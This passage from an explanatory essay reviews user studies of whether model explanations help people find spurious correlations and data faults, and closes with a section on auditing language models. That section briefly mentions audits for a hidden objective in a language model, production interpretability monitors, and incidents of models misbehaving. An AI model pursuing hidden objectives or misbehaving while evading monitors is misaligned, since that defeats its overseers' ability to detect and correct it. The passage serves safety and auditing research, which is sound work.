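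In a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when people don't know what to look for. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, and warned only some that the model might rely on a spurious signal. One group saw only the model's predictions. The others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad, a type of saliency map; the training images that had most influenced a prediction; or TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined beforehand. The table gives the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

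| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning, but their table shows some effect. Among people who had no warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. The drop means little for influential training images, since the sound model also got a 3. SmoothGrad and TCAV did make people somewhat more doubtful of the faulty model than of the sound one. But a 3 means the typical tester was undecided, and an undecided tester may well approve the model. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV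 tended to reject the faulty model.

The same paper also reports computed tests on medical images. In one, the researchers added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a model to estimate bone age. Saliency maps highlighted the tag when it was present, but when an X-ray had no tag, the maps did not reliably show that the model was flawed. When the spurious signal was a blurred background instead of a tag, the maps did not reliably reveal it even in images that contained it.

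The maps also raised false alarms, partly highlighting the tag for a sound model that ignored it. An engineer who suspects the tag could take such a map as confirmation and waste time repairing a model that works.

### Data scientists and their own tools

The Adebayo studies tested people with mixed backgrounds on images. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists work with tables of data, which are closer to the loan example. The researchers describe their study as a response to the complaint about "inmates running the asylum", because it tests existing tools on the people meant to use them. Six participants used generalised additive models, which people can read directly because each feature's contribution can be plotted as a curve. The other five used SHAP. Everyone received a tutorial and a model that predicted whether a person earned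 more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built in problems that data scientists had told them were common.

| Problem | What the researchers asked about | Participants who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ages of some high earners replaced by the average, 38 | Age and income | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | Type of employer and income | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | Each column and income | 3 of 11 |
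| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | Hours and income | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 | Whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Only 20 wrong predictions to learn from | How to make the model more accurate | 8 of 11 |

In the first four problems, the group had 44 chances to find a fault and found one 11 times, although each question named the feature concerned. Nearly everyone realised that data from 1994 might be out of date, but noticing that doesn't require an explanation tool. The tools may still have helped, because the counts don't show how many faults the same people would have found with ordinary charts of the data.

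Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Many trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools were publicly available. Many also leaned towards deploying a model even when they had noticed something suspicious. This happened even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, though less often among the more experienced.

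A 2025 test with developers gave similar results. For the last of the three surveys in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, 21 people, two-thirds of them computer science students, used LIME and SHAP to check a model that predicts house prices in California. The data contained two planted faults. A quarter of the districts with expensive houses had false income figures, and the names of two features, longitude and number of households, were swapped. Two participants found a fault using SHAP, and one found a fault using LIME. Yet the participants generally felt they understood the model, had confidence in it and found the explanations plausible.

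The swapped names should have been easy to catch. An attribution would have shown that latitude mattered a lot and longitude hardly at all, which is strange for house prices. Longitudes in California are around −120, so if the swap also appeared in the raw records, anyone who looked at them would have seen districts with a negative number of households. The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether LIME and SHAP failed to help or distracted people from the data. Both methods are general aids to understanding a model, not dedicated debugging tools, and many participants had little experience.

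*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) gives people a narrower job. It covers models that first recognise concepts in an image and then base their answer on those concepts. Six computer science graduate students looked through the concepts in four tasks and marked those they considered spurious, so that a developer could remove them and retrain the model. This is a sensible use of human judgement, but the students knew they were looking for spurious concepts, so the exercise can't show whether they would have noticed a problem in a model that seemed to work.

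### Why suspicion helps

People in these studies did better when they knew roughly what was wrong, for several reasons. A developer can see a hospital tag on a saliency map only by looking at an image that contains the tag, and at the map for the answer that the tag produces. TCAV can test for the tag only after somebody has thought of it. A highlighted region looks wrong only to a person who expected the model to use a different one.

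Experience may help in the same way. In an earlier survey of 17 people for *Explainability for Embedding AI*, none of the less experienced participants was confident that LIME or SHAP would help them detect problems, while half of the experienced ones saw at least some benefit. The paper suggests that experienced developers may use the tools to confirm what they already suspect, which can be useful but can also entrench a mistaken belief. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents judged explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge. When the two disagree, the developer can't tell from the comparison whether the model or the explanation is at fault, and an explanation that agrees with expert knowledge may still be wrong.

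But a developer who already suspects a particular fault often doesn't need an explanation, because they can test the model directly. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the model relied on the source tag by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues first used the same kind of test to establish which models were faulty, and it gave a clearer answer than any saliency map in the study. They added the spurious signal to images that the model had put in other categories, and called the model faulty if more than 85% of its answers changed to the category that went with the signal.

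Explanations would therefore be most valuable for suggesting faults that nobody has thought of, but the experiments with people give the weakest support for this use. The source tag shows that explanations can reveal such faults. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against the 2022 study, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a computed score for comparing them. Such a score can show that explanations contain some trace of the fault, but not that a busy engineer would notice it.

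Programs like SpRAy may work better, because nobody has to notice one strange map among thousands. The program picks out unusual groups of maps, and a person then decides whether each group reflects a fault and checks by changing the input. The evidence for this approach is still mostly a few striking examples.

### Auditing language models

Auditors of language models look for faults that are harder to picture than a tag in a corner. In an audit by Marks and colleagues (2025), teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. One mechanistic interpretability technique for such work is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features people can often recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

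Guo and colleagues devised their own, simpler task inspired by that audit. They trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. A judge then saw a comment and up to five of the most important features from a sparse autoencoder, and had to say whether the model had been trained on toxic comments.

Their method treats an explanation as valuable only if it improves a decision, and compares two quantities. The first is how well an ideal reasoner could do with the information. The second is how much the explanation improves the decisions of an actual judge. With three features, the ideal reasoner could do almost as well as possible. The actual judge gained far less:

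| Features shown | Gain in the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 percentage points |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

So the features contained nearly everything the judge needed, but the judge made little use of it. Evaluating explanations only by how much information they contain could therefore mislead. However, the judge was another language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person, and a human auditor might do better or worse. The task also named the fault in advance, which made it easier in that respect than searching for an unknown objective.

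Companies that build language models now use interpretability in their own safety work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops Claude, has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more. Another reason is that Anthropic has to investigate incidents in which its models misbehaved, and wants to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

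According to Lindsey, the team has had some success in translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on these tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic has little reason to pay for uninformative monitors, so this is good evidence that developers find such tools worth running, but it doesn't measure how many faults they catch. The incident investigations also start from a known problem, and explanations have tended to work best in that situation.

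Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving practical problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. Both teams build tools for people like themselves, which is close to what Miller and his co-authors complained about in 2017. But the users of these tools are researchers and developers, and the teams can find out fairly quickly whether a tool works for them.

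In a talk, Ulrike von Luxburg argued that an organisation under audit can also hide what matters from an outside auditor by choosing explanations that are faithful only in some sense. Jessica Hullman (2023) describes the talk on a statistics blog.

### Which uses the tests support

The tests support using explanations to suggest possible faults that are visible and sit in one place, such as snow, a tag or a word from a message header. The developer should then check each suggestion by changing the input and rerunning the model, because a map can miss a real fault or highlight something the model ignores. There is much less support for using explanations to find mislabelled training images or faults with no clear outline, such as a blurred background.

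The evidence for tables of data is discouraging. Only four of the 11 data scientists noticed the false ages, even when the question was about age. In the loan example, the SHAP table might lead a developer to discover monthly salaries entered in a yearly column, but a lender shouldn't count on it. A plain chart of the salaries would probably show a cluster of applicants with about a twelfth of the usual income, and would take less training to read.

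Auditors get less from these results than developers do. An auditor investigating a specific complaint knows what to look for, and can use an explanation as a lead before testing the model directly. But an auditor certifying a model needs to know whether it has faults that nobody has mentioned. In the 2022 study, people in that position were typically undecided about a model that relied on a spurious signal. Reasonable-looking explanations are therefore weak evidence that a model is sound.
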